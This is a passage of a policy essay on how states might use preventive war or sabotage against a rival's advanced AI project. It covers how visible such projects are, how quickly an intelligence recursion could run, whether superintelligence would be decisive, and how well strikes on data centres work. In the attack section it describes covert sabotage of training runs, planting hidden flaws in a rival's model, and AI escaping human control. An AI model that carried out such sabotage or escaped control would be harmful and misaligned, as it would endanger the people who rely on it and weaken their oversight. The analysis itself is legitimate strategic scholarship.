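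Companies expect to earn back the extremely high cost of building advanced AI from customers, so that cost alone doesn't show that the first model fits better. If the net cost k is zero, the third condition above can be met only if detection is certain, and if the project makes a profit, no amount of detection is enough. On this reasoning, the visibility of data centres won't deter anyone from building AI, because the builders have good reasons to build it anyway.

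This is too pessimistic in two ways. First, the condition leaves out the harm an attack does to its victim. In the first model, the target does as well in a war as under the terms it would otherwise get, so if attacked it loses only what it spent on arming. A country whose largest data centres were destroyed, or that found itself at war with a nuclear power, would lose far more, and its leaders would give more weight to the risk of being caught. Second, a government could give up some AI without giving up all of it. If its companies could still sell ordinary AI products, it would lose only what an intelligence recursion would add. That might still be a lot, but the threat of attack is more likely to deter one late, dangerous step than a whole industry.

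A deal could also replace the attack, and its chances depend on timing too. In a later paper on nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when the state watching it believes it is close to success, and unlikely in between. Sanctions may be enough to enforce an early deal, while a late one is enforced by the prospect of immediate conflict. A late deal also has to offer the rising state more, so a state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and continue its programme. If AI works similarly, a country with a lead would have a reason to let the danger grow before negotiating seriously.

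### What outsiders can see of an AI project

The signs of AI progress differ greatly in how easily a foreign government can observe them.

| Sign | How visible it is | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | High. They take up a lot of land, give off heat and take a long time to build | Who is using the computers, and what for |
| Electricity use | High for the largest sites | Whether the power goes to training new models or serving customers |
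| Chip purchases | Fairly high, because few companies make the best chips | Where chips end up, and who rents them |
| Released models | Complete. Anyone can test them | How much better the unreleased ones are |
| Internal models | Low without spies or leaks | How close they are to automating research |
| Algorithms | Low. They are ideas and code, which are easy to copy and hide | How much capability a given number of chips yields |
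| Share of research done by AI | Very low. Even insiders may disagree about it | When the lead might start to widen quickly |

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the Perry World House volume, argues for watching hardware. Training the most capable models takes a huge amount of computing power. The best chips come from a short supply chain that runs through Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Companies and governments can already make informed estimates of how much computing power others have.

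He also explains why even an exact count wouldn't be enough. A country can use a data center on someone else's territory, and Chinese companies have reportedly flown suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American chip controls. The same chips can do many jobs. And a developer with better algorithms gets more out of each chip, so two countries with equal hardware could have very different AI capabilities.

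Rivals can mostly see how large a project is, but the signs of how close it is to the dangerous stage are hidden. A government that counts data centres is roughly like the watcher in Bas and Coe's model that knows a programme exists but doesn't know how far along it is. It may also have no sharp change to look for. IAPS points out that the United States could add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so no single step would prompt China to intervene.

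Released models used to lag only slightly behind what the leading laboratories could do, but they are now a poorer guide. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have far stronger models than the ones they sell. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be safely released, and some are discussing whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies for good. If that happened, a foreign government that tested every product on the market would learn only the minimum that American laboratories could do, and the gap between released and unreleased models could widen without that government noticing.

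However, Mills had more than two dozen sources. If that many people will talk to a journalist, a foreign intelligence service can probably learn a good deal too. Brundage cites research by the American think tank RAND that found leading AI companies were years away from reliable protection against sophisticated state hackers. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's systems in 2023. But a government might learn from partial leaks that its rival has much stronger models without learning how strong they are or what they are used for. It would then have more reason to worry, but hardly any better idea of when to act.

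Spying also can't reveal where a rival's research will lead. IAPS notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could have accurate intelligence on American laboratories and still be surprised because they expected the approach to stall.

### Whether faster progress would be safer

If uncertainty causes wars, one remedy is to get through the uncertain period quickly. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist in the Perry World House volume, argues for this and sees the ambiguous years before AGI as the main danger. Governments in those years know that something important is coming, but not how far others have got, what they intend or what would provoke them.

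Kreps's reasoning starts from the security dilemma, which she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When one state makes itself safer, others can't be sure that its new capability is only for defence, so they assume the worst and arm in turn. Eventually, striking soon can look better than waiting to face a stronger enemy. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

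Kreps sees AGI itself as part of the solution. Governments could use it to work out in advance how sanctions, a blockade or a military move would look to the other side. Each country could keep its own system but agree on common methods and formats, so that their forecasts became more alike. Leaders who expected similar consequences would be less likely to go to war by mistake.

All this depends on Kreps's explicit assumption of moderate transparency. Important governments and rival companies could follow progress through published tests, the scale of training and what developers disclose about their models, without needing to see the code or the training data. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that is open while its rival is secretive may fall behind, and China in particular might prefer secrecy. She hopes that states would become more open in small, verifiable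 steps, since even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

Her argument depends mostly on that assumption. It in effect compares fast, open progress with slow, secretive progress, and the first is more reassuring. Slow progress that everyone could follow would presumably be at least as safe, and fast, secret progress could be worse than either. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. That now looks much too long, and a shorter wait weakens the case for accelerating.

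Uncertainty may be less dangerous than she supposes. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that can't foresee shifts in power and have to estimate them from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states know which shifts are coming. Both effects could be real, since doubt about the future may restrain a government in ordinary times, while doubt about a rival's moves during a crisis makes the government more likely to misjudge them.

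Brundage disagrees with Kreps in the same volume and thinks the speed itself is dangerous. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Companies and countries that race towards this will neglect safety and security, and some already do. By 2025, outside testers typically got a few days or weeks to test a model, whereas a couple of years earlier developers sometimes held a finished model back for many months. The published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

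One crisis Brundage fears is preventive war, which he calls preemptive. He accepts that the Cold War eventually became fairly stable, but points out that this took decades of strategic thinking, diplomacy and contact between the two militaries. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and a government that thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other and do serious damage before any human understands what is happening. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes.

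The volume's editors say the dispute depends on whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely. There is some reason to think it does, since a company racing its competitors doesn't want to publish the methods that put it ahead, and a government that thinks the race is about survival will tell its laboratories to say less. Kreps wants both speed and transparency, but pursuing speed may destroy transparency.

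Bas and Coe's model supports Kreps's view that better information reduces mistaken wars, but on speed it mostly supports Brundage. If the last stage of a programme becomes much easier, the watcher usually attacks sooner, because each period of waiting carries a higher risk that the rival will finish. This makes war more likely, including war by mistake. Speeding up the early stages usually has a similar effect. A small speed-up of the last stage has the opposite effect, because the watcher doesn't change its plans and the rival more often finishes before the watcher acts.

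### How long a rival would have to react

A rival can safely wait for a warning only if it would still have time to act on it. For AI, that depends mainly on how long an intelligence recursion would take to produce superintelligence, and estimates range from days to years.

The dispute began with *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. It examines a basic assumption behind any plan to stop dangerous AI by force, which is that outsiders can detect some level of progress and interrupt it in time. Abecassis argues that a recursion could happen within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, in which case a threat to attack once it starts would be useless.

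Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction that Abecassis was criticizing. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), he and Khoja reply that most projections have takeoff lasting months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt the project. They add that if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence, states could agree to act on an earlier sign that they could see reliably. IAPS also expects a takeoff of months to years, and thinks China would probably notice in time. It allows that an algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, but thinks this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

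The estimates matter because a response takes time. Suppose a foreign intelligence service needs six weeks to become confident that a recursion has started, the country's leaders need two weeks to decide, and an attack takes a week to carry out. A recursion that lasted three weeks would be over before the service had finished its assessment. One that lasted nine months would leave about thirty weeks for warnings and negotiation before an attack had to begin. A government can shorten some of these steps by preparing for them, and Hendrycks and Khoja think military hackers need little reason to plan how they would disrupt a rival's data centres. Deciding whether the evidence is good enough is harder to prepare for, particularly if the decision might start a nuclear war.

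The start of a recursion may also be unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully autonomous research from research in which AI assists people, but a laboratory could move gradually from assisted to autonomous research as its researchers approved more and more work they hadn't really checked. The months Hendrycks and Khoja count on would begin when research became autonomous, but a rival's time to respond would begin only when it realized this, which could be much later.

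Nobody has seen a recursion run its course, so a government would have to plan without knowing how long one would take. If it expected years, it could keep watching, but if it thought weeks were possible, it couldn't safely wait for the recursion to start. It would have to respond to something earlier, such as a very large new data centre or a report that AI was doing most of a laboratory's research. The data centre would be easy to see but might only be serving customers, while the report would be stronger evidence but much harder to confirm. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and the possibility of sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken escalation, but they regard this as a danger of building superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal.

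## Whether advanced AI would be decisive, and whether leaders believe it

A government watching a rival's AI project also has to judge how much it would lose if the project succeeded. That depends mainly on whether the AI could disarm a nuclear-armed country. Experts disagree about whether it could, and a government would act on what its leaders believed, even if they were wrong.

### The case that it would be decisive

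*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, argues that superintelligence would speed up all military research. (Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) If only one country had superintelligence, that country could get many new weapons before anyone else, perhaps including some nobody has yet imagined. The paper compares this possible advantage with that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs.

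Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country subdue its opponents while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. It might come from a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, from devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or from much better drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also cancel those deterrents, and only this amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. AI might find every mobile missile launcher on land, or make the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could no longer hide. It might also make missile defence work. These capabilities could work together, since a defence that would never stop a thousand missiles might stop the ten that survived a first strike. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't estimate how likely any of this is.

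*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of what faster research could do. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. If by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast, the next decade would bring a century of progress at the earlier pace. Before the last of the twelve went on its first deployment, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what anyone expected at the end of the submarine's service life. One possible route is superconductors, which are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance a metal hull causes. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures and would be easier to use at sea, but as of February 2026 they had no confirmed breakthrough.

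The example assumes that faster research leads to equally fast progress in sensors at sea. Somebody would still have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans, which AI might speed up much less, and the submarines' owners would have AI too.

### Fearon's case against

James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why a shift in power can cause war, doubts that AI would produce a decisive shift. He gives his reasons in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), a chapter of the Perry World House volume. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence.

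Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy its cities. A nuclear state can destroy them without winning a battle, so its safety no longer depends on the size of its army or economy. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its bombs make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. If he's right, subnuclear dominance might help a country take marginal territory, but not conquer a nuclear rival.

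To escape this situation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon imagines a debate with someone who keeps proposing new powers for AI:

- AI might hack into a country's nuclear command system and disable it. The country could respond by disconnecting the system from outside networks much more thoroughly than today.
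- AI might get around this by brainwashing or blackmailing the officers in charge, or even the country's leaders. Fearon has no answer to this one, but he isn't sure that nuclear weapons would be among our five biggest problems if it happened.
- AI might perfect missile defence. Fearon doubts that physics and engineering allow it, and a bomb doesn't have to travel by missile. A country could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory in advance, as traffickers do with drugs.
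- AI might detect every smuggling attempt. Fearon just replies that this "would really be something".

He calls this kind of debate "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AI can do anything physics allows, no defence is worth discussing, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. Racing to get such powers first would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

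He therefore looks for limits that would apply to even the greatest intelligence. It can't break the laws of physics. It can't predict a truly random choice, so a general who secretly tosses coins to choose a route of attack is unpredictable at least until the order goes out. And it can't forecast events that depend on a vast number of small interactions, such as whether two countries will be at war in a given year, because nobody could collect the necessary information.

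The most important limit on a first strike is that nobody can rehearse one. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time, with thousands of steps that could go wrong. AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on assumptions that only a real attack could test. If the defender has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. Even at 99.9% per launcher, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one survives.

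The chances might not be independent, though, because a single flaw in the software that all the launchers share could let a hacker disable them together. Cyberattack therefore seems more dangerous to a nuclear deterrent than better tracking. Fearon answers that a communications failure would be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before anyone repaired the damage.

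### Geist's computational argument

Fearon draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), in which Edward Geist of RAND makes a stronger claim. An attacker hunting for launchers and submarines has to combine readings from many instruments and work out which readings come from the same object, a task called sensor fusion. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that some of these problems are intractable for any computer, perhaps even a quantum one. The defender can also make them as hard as it likes by adding decoys.

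The difficulty grows quickly with the number of objects. If two sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them up. With twenty objects each, there are more than two billion billion. Computers have fast methods for finding the best match between two lists, but nobody knows a method that is always fast for three or more lists.

Results like these concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and a good approximation is usually enough for everyday problems. It may not be enough for an attacker who could lose a city for each missile that survives, and the defender can use decoys to make finding its launchers one of the hard cases. The argument is weaker if the attacker can avoid the problem. A new sensor might give readings clear enough to need little analysis, or hackers might get the launchers' positions from the defender's own computers.

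### What Fearon's argument leaves open

Fearon concludes that the risk of decisive AI weapons is too small to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction and spread distrust.

Much of his case depends on defenders having time to respond, which a gradual approach would probably give them. That makes a decisive advantage less likely. But some of the responses he describes are alarming, such as bombs hidden in a rival's territory and missiles that accept no further commands after launch. He acknowledges that such measures could bring new dangers, and that fear of a first strike could make each side more willing to shoot during a crisis. So AI could make nuclear war more likely without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

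He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that become threats in their own right. A government that feared its rival would lose control of a superintelligence could agree with everything he says about nuclear weapons and still want to stop the project.

### Why estimates of decisiveness differ so much

Delaney put the chance that sole possession of superintelligence would prove decisive above 50%, and one of his readers put it below 10%. Delaney described several ways it could be decisive, such as outgrowing the rest of the world, inventing wonder weapons, or undermining rivals' second-strike forces, any one of which might be enough. The reader doubted nearly all of the proposed weapons, saying, for example, that drone swarms might have countermeasures and that becoming better than the best human hackers seemed very hard.

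Fairly small disagreements about each route can produce this gap. If there are five independent routes and each has a 15% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 56%. If each has a 2% chance, that chance falls to just under 10%.

The routes aren't independent, because one precaution, such as bombs hidden abroad, could defeat several of them at once, which favours the lower estimate. But the reader's point about hackers is weaker now, as Pruet and colleagues cite cybersecurity as an area where models improved rapidly. Neither estimate specifies a time frame, though a country that had superintelligence to itself for twenty years would have a much better chance than one whose rivals caught up in two.

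The gap matters because it could decide whether an attack was worthwhile. Suppose two equal states share each period's benefit evenly and, as in the earlier examples, value the next period at 0.9 times the present one. Lasting peace is then worth 5 to each. If the leader's AI turns out to be decisive, the other state gets nothing after the current period, so waiting is worth only 0.5. Here is how likely a decisive advantage has to be before attacking is the better choice:

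| Share of the benefits that an attack would destroy | Value of attacking now, at even odds | Chance of a decisive advantage that makes attacking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 | Above 56% |
| A tenth | 4.5 | Above 11% |

A state that accepted the reader's estimate should leave the project alone in both cases. If it put the chance a little over 50%, it should avoid a very destructive war but would have reason to consider a less destructive attack, such as sabotage. The leader could raise both thresholds by offering concessions.

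### Whether rivals could copy their way back

A lead has to last long enough for its holder to use it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the Perry World House volume, expect the major powers to reach each important milestone at about the same time. They add that a country briefly ahead would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last, and so would be less tempted to gamble on it.

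Recent experience mostly supports them. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable AI systems. Chinese developers can cheaply reproduce some abilities of American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese essay on the state of AI, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone can download, came fourth in an independent comparison of 189 models in the summer. Either country could also steal from the other. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first.

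Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an intelligence recursion could outpace all this. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does AI research, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The first country to do it might stay ahead for years or indefinitely. A rival that stole a three-month-old model would be as far behind as one that is two and a half years behind at today's pace.

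However, the thief would also get the automated researchers and could start its own recursion. Its progress would depend largely on how many chips it had. With a tenth as many as the leader, it could run only about a tenth as many researchers and would probably fall behind again.

Copying also gets harder when developers keep their best models to themselves, as American companies now do, because rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. They would have to steal the model or work out the methods independently. So copying probably keeps a lead small while progress is gradual and developers sell their best models, but does much less to limit the lead once recursive self-improvement is under way in secret.

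### What leaders have to believe

Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not agree with him. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller distinguishes strategic reality from strategic perception and argues that the actual rate of progress matters less for stability than what decision-makers expect. A government might attack because it feared a rival's first strike, even if that strike would never have worked. A government that thought AI was mostly hype would do nothing, even if its deterrent was about to become useless.

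Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, learn from them by spying, and then put the technology to better use. An attack would spoil that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. To help avert attacks, Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war. He admits that the American government has little say in this, because companies looking for investors have good reason to exaggerate.

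Stokes gives leaders a further reason to doubt that AGI would be decisive. He describes five ways it could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and effects on politics. To gain power from AGI, a country has to find tasks that AGI does well and more cheaply than the alternatives, and some of the five changes could weaken the country that built it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to absorb AI cannot benefit from it, even when it is plentiful.

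Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said in the same set of interviews that decision-makers are told both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another expert thought officials had enough information but hadn't come to believe it "viscerally". This lack of conviction may restrain officials for now, but it also means that a dramatic demonstration could change their minds quickly.

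American beliefs have already changed a good deal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how a few people with shared backgrounds in AI policy did key work on the 2022 export controls on advanced chips to China. After ChatGPT came out that November, important members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI.

### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

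Chinese leaders could believe that AI will transform the economy without expecting superintelligence, and they could expect superintelligence without thinking that it would neutralize China's nuclear deterrent. There is strong evidence that they expect AI to transform the economy, but very little that they think superintelligence would neutralize the deterrent, which is the belief that matters most for preventive war.

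Chan (2026) told Congress in testimony that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology rather than to reach AGI. China's new Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, fits this fairly well. It mentions exploring "pathways toward" AGI, but in a passage that also covers robots, industry-specific models and practical uses. *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua's summary of Xi Jinping's message at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, describes AI as a new engine of economic growth that should be a trusted tool for humanity.

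China's priorities may help explain why the American lead in AI hasn't caused more trouble already. Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University raised the question at a Washington event that AEI (2025), an American think tank, described. He said that if he were Xi and heard what American laboratories say about AI, he would find even a narrow American lead almost intolerable. AEI answered that Chinese policymakers care much more about spreading AI through the economy in the near term.

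Other specialists think this underestimates China's ambition. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Party wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, and believes each helps the other. The Wire China calls it a misconception that Beijing's focus on adoption means it isn't serious about AGI. Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writes that the Party leadership sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

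Stokes thinks the truth is a messy mix of several interpretations. Some of the disagreement may also come from the word AGI, because a government can want human-level AI for its factories and army without expecting anything far beyond that. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that Chinese AI companies similarly seem convinced about AGI but not superintelligence. Yet some now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

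The clearest change in 2026 concerns loss of control. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai speech, Arcesati points out that the speech was the first time Xi is known to have mentioned losing control of AI specifically. She doubts this shows that he shares the international AI safety community's worries. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further and warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* didn't call for slowing down, and the warning may have been only the journal's own view.

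A later commentary, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), describes AI as different from every existing technology because it improves itself so quickly and its future is so uncertain. It calls for keeping AI under human control and criticizes countries that treat it as a weapon or put their own security above that of others. None of these texts predicts that American AI will disarm China. They show growing concern that a rival's AI could escape control, which is the other motive for an attack but also a reason to cooperate. After meeting Xi in November, President Trump said they had agreed to work on "joint guardrails".

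Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately think, particularly about a possible attack. The government's rules for AI companies may be better evidence. Chinese developers still let anyone download some of their best models, and Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that Xi reaffirmed his support for this in July. A government that expected the next few models to settle the balance of power would probably not let its companies give them away. But the policy is weaker evidence while Chinese models trail American ones, because the Americans have little to gain from them. Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access. If it does, the motive could be fear of AI's power or a wish to protect commercial secrets.

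Chinese leaders may find it easy to believe that falling behind would be disastrous. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) link Xi's warning to a long-standing Chinese story about how the country suffered for missing earlier technological revolutions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was glad in late 2025 that Beijing didn't seem convinced about AGI, because a country that is convinced late finds it harder to catch up, according to a remark quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. If Chinese leaders came to see AI as decisive while the gap was still small, they could respond by investing in chips and talent and by spying, but if they were convinced only after American AI had begun improving itself, they might have no peaceful way left to catch up.

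## What sabotage or a military strike could achieve

A government that expected a rival's AI to be decisive could use an attack to stop the developer from training its next model, or from running many copies of the present one, but it couldn't undo the last two years of progress. Chips and buildings are fairly easy to destroy, but a trained model is much harder to get rid of because it is a file of numbers, called weights, and even the largest would fit on a handful of hard drives. A company that keeps copies in several cities doesn't lose its model when it loses a building, and its researchers still know how they trained it.

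Losing chips would hurt a country most once AI does the research itself. An attack that destroyed nine-tenths of its chips during an intelligence recursion would also immediately remove about nine-tenths of its research workforce, though the remaining tenth could resume work right away.

### The main kinds of attack

The times in this table are rough guesses at how long a rich country would take to rebuild if it wanted to do so quickly. Nobody has tested them on an AI superpower.

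| Kind of attack | What the target loses | Time to replace it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert interference | Part of a training run, and some trust in the resulting model | Weeks to months | Chips, earlier models, staff |
| Open cyberattack | Use of some computers, and any data without a backup | Days to months | Most chips, copied models, staff |
| Strike on power supply | Use of the sites that depend on it | Months, sometimes years | Nearly all chips, models, staff |
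| Strike on data centres | Chips and buildings | One to three years per site | Other sites, copied models, most staff |
| Disruption of chip supply | Future chips | Three years or more for a new factory | Every chip already installed |

Covert interference aims to make a training run fail, or produce a worse model, without the developer realizing it was sabotaged. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could do severe damage with little diplomatic fallout, because the results of training are hard to predict and a developer may blame its own mistakes. But developers save copies of a model as they train it. If they notice a fault after a month, they can go back to an earlier copy and lose roughly that month, plus the time spent looking for the cause. Distrust of the model may last longer than the delay. IAPS suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to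 have done so, and that the United States might then not dare to use the model for military work. A bluff could be nearly as effective as real sabotage until engineers had checked the model.

Organizations with good backups can recover quickly from an open cyberattack. In June 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence, crippled the shipping company Maersk. Its chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Recovery would take much longer if the attack physically damaged scarce equipment. Defenders also tend to fix the weakness that let the attackers in, so the same attack seldom works twice.

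Missiles and bombs destroy the chips themselves, but a fast-growing industry replaces them sooner than one might expect. Suppose a country's AI computing power doubles every year and stands at 100 units when an attack destroys 90. If new chips still arrive on schedule, the country stays 90 units short of its plan, and that shortfall matters less and less as the total grows:

| Time since the attack | Planned computing power | Actual computing power | How far behind plan |
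|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

The table overstates the defender's recovery in some ways, since new chips need buildings and power, investors might not want to pay for the next target, and the country never gets back the experiments it would have run in the first year. But it leaves out a way to recover faster. Much of a country's AI computing power serves customers or belongs to companies that are not in the lead, and the government could give that power to the leading project. Suppose the project had 20 of the original 100 units. If it received all 10 that survived, it would have half of what it had before. If the attack had destroyed only 50 units, the project could receive the other 50, two and a half times what it started with. A limited strike could therefore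 speed up the project that the attacker wanted to stop.

A strike on the power supply would stop the same computers without destroying them. Repairs might take months, or years if the utility had to wait for large custom-built equipment, but the owner could meanwhile move chips to sites that still had electricity. IAPS also considers nuclear explosions high above the United States, which could damage electronics across the country and set AI back by years. Such an attack would cripple the economy, so Washington would hardly treat it as a limited move against AI.

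If the attacker disrupts the supply of chips instead, existing computers keep running and the losses build up slowly. TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan are hard to replace. The company began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production only in late 2024. If no new chips arrived for two years, the country in the example would still have 100 units instead of the planned 400, which would put it two years behind. If it had also lost 90 of its original units, it would be more than five years behind.

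Cutting off the supply of new chips would hardly slow a project that already had enough to finish. It would achieve the most years before superintelligence, when governments have the least evidence that they need to take such a risk. It would also harm Chinese developers who depend on foreign chips, and an attack on Taiwan's factories would probably be part of a much larger war.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

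Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor in 1981 is the usual example of a successful preventive strike, but the evidence for its success is mixed. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and so lost that route to a bomb. But the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concluded that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The new programme relied on enriching uranium, which was harder and slower, and Iraq managed it badly. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

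Defenders of Israel's strike on the reactor reply that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. There is no agreed estimate of the strike's effect. It could have delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years or brought it closer, depending on how hard Iraq would have tried if Israel had left the reactor alone.

The Israeli strike on Syria in September 2007 had the best result. It destroyed a reactor that was close to completion, according to American intelligence, and Syria is not known to have tried to build another. The delay has lasted 19 years so far. It is uncertain how much of that delay the strike caused, because Syria had depended on North Korean help and fell into civil war in 2011.

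Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. It probably broke about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Officials in the Obama administration reportedly estimated that the sabotage campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that it had done little lasting harm, since Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing. A delay of a year or less seems more likely, because Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013.

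Estimates of how long the Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 delayed Iran's nuclear program varied even more. In a leaked early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated a few months. A week or so later the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said many years. Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Iran might have needed years to rebuild its large plants but only months to start enriching again on a small scale. One to two years is a reasonable estimate for the plants, but not for a crude bomb made from uranium Iran already had.

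The United States and Israel began a much longer campaign in February 2026, and there is no reliable figure for the delay it has caused. *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026) reported in August that officials and experts thought the war might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. Iran appeared to have kept most of its highly enriched uranium. Before the campaign, UN inspectors had estimated this stock at about 970 pounds, enough for nine or ten bombs after a few weeks of further processing. In November, *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026) reported the Israeli expert Ephraim Asculai's view that the strikes delayed Iran significantly but left it with the resources to rebuild.

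A trained model is like the surviving uranium in that it is compact and holds much of the value of past work, whereas data centres, like centrifuge halls, are large and hard to move. Model weights are even harder to eliminate than uranium, because a company can make as many copies as it likes, while Iran has only one stock of uranium.

Syria lost its programme when one building was destroyed, probably because it had little expertise of its own. The United States and China have thousands of AI researchers and many data centres, so they are much more like Iraq and Iran, and they are far richer than those two countries.

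Iran has also barred UN inspectors from its most sensitive sites. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm over one of them, Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. According to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*, a secondhand report, Western officials think Iran is now more likely to pursue a bomb in secret than it was before the first strikes. An attack on an AI project could also drive the work into secrecy, and the attacker would then find it harder to tell when the danger was returning.

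### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

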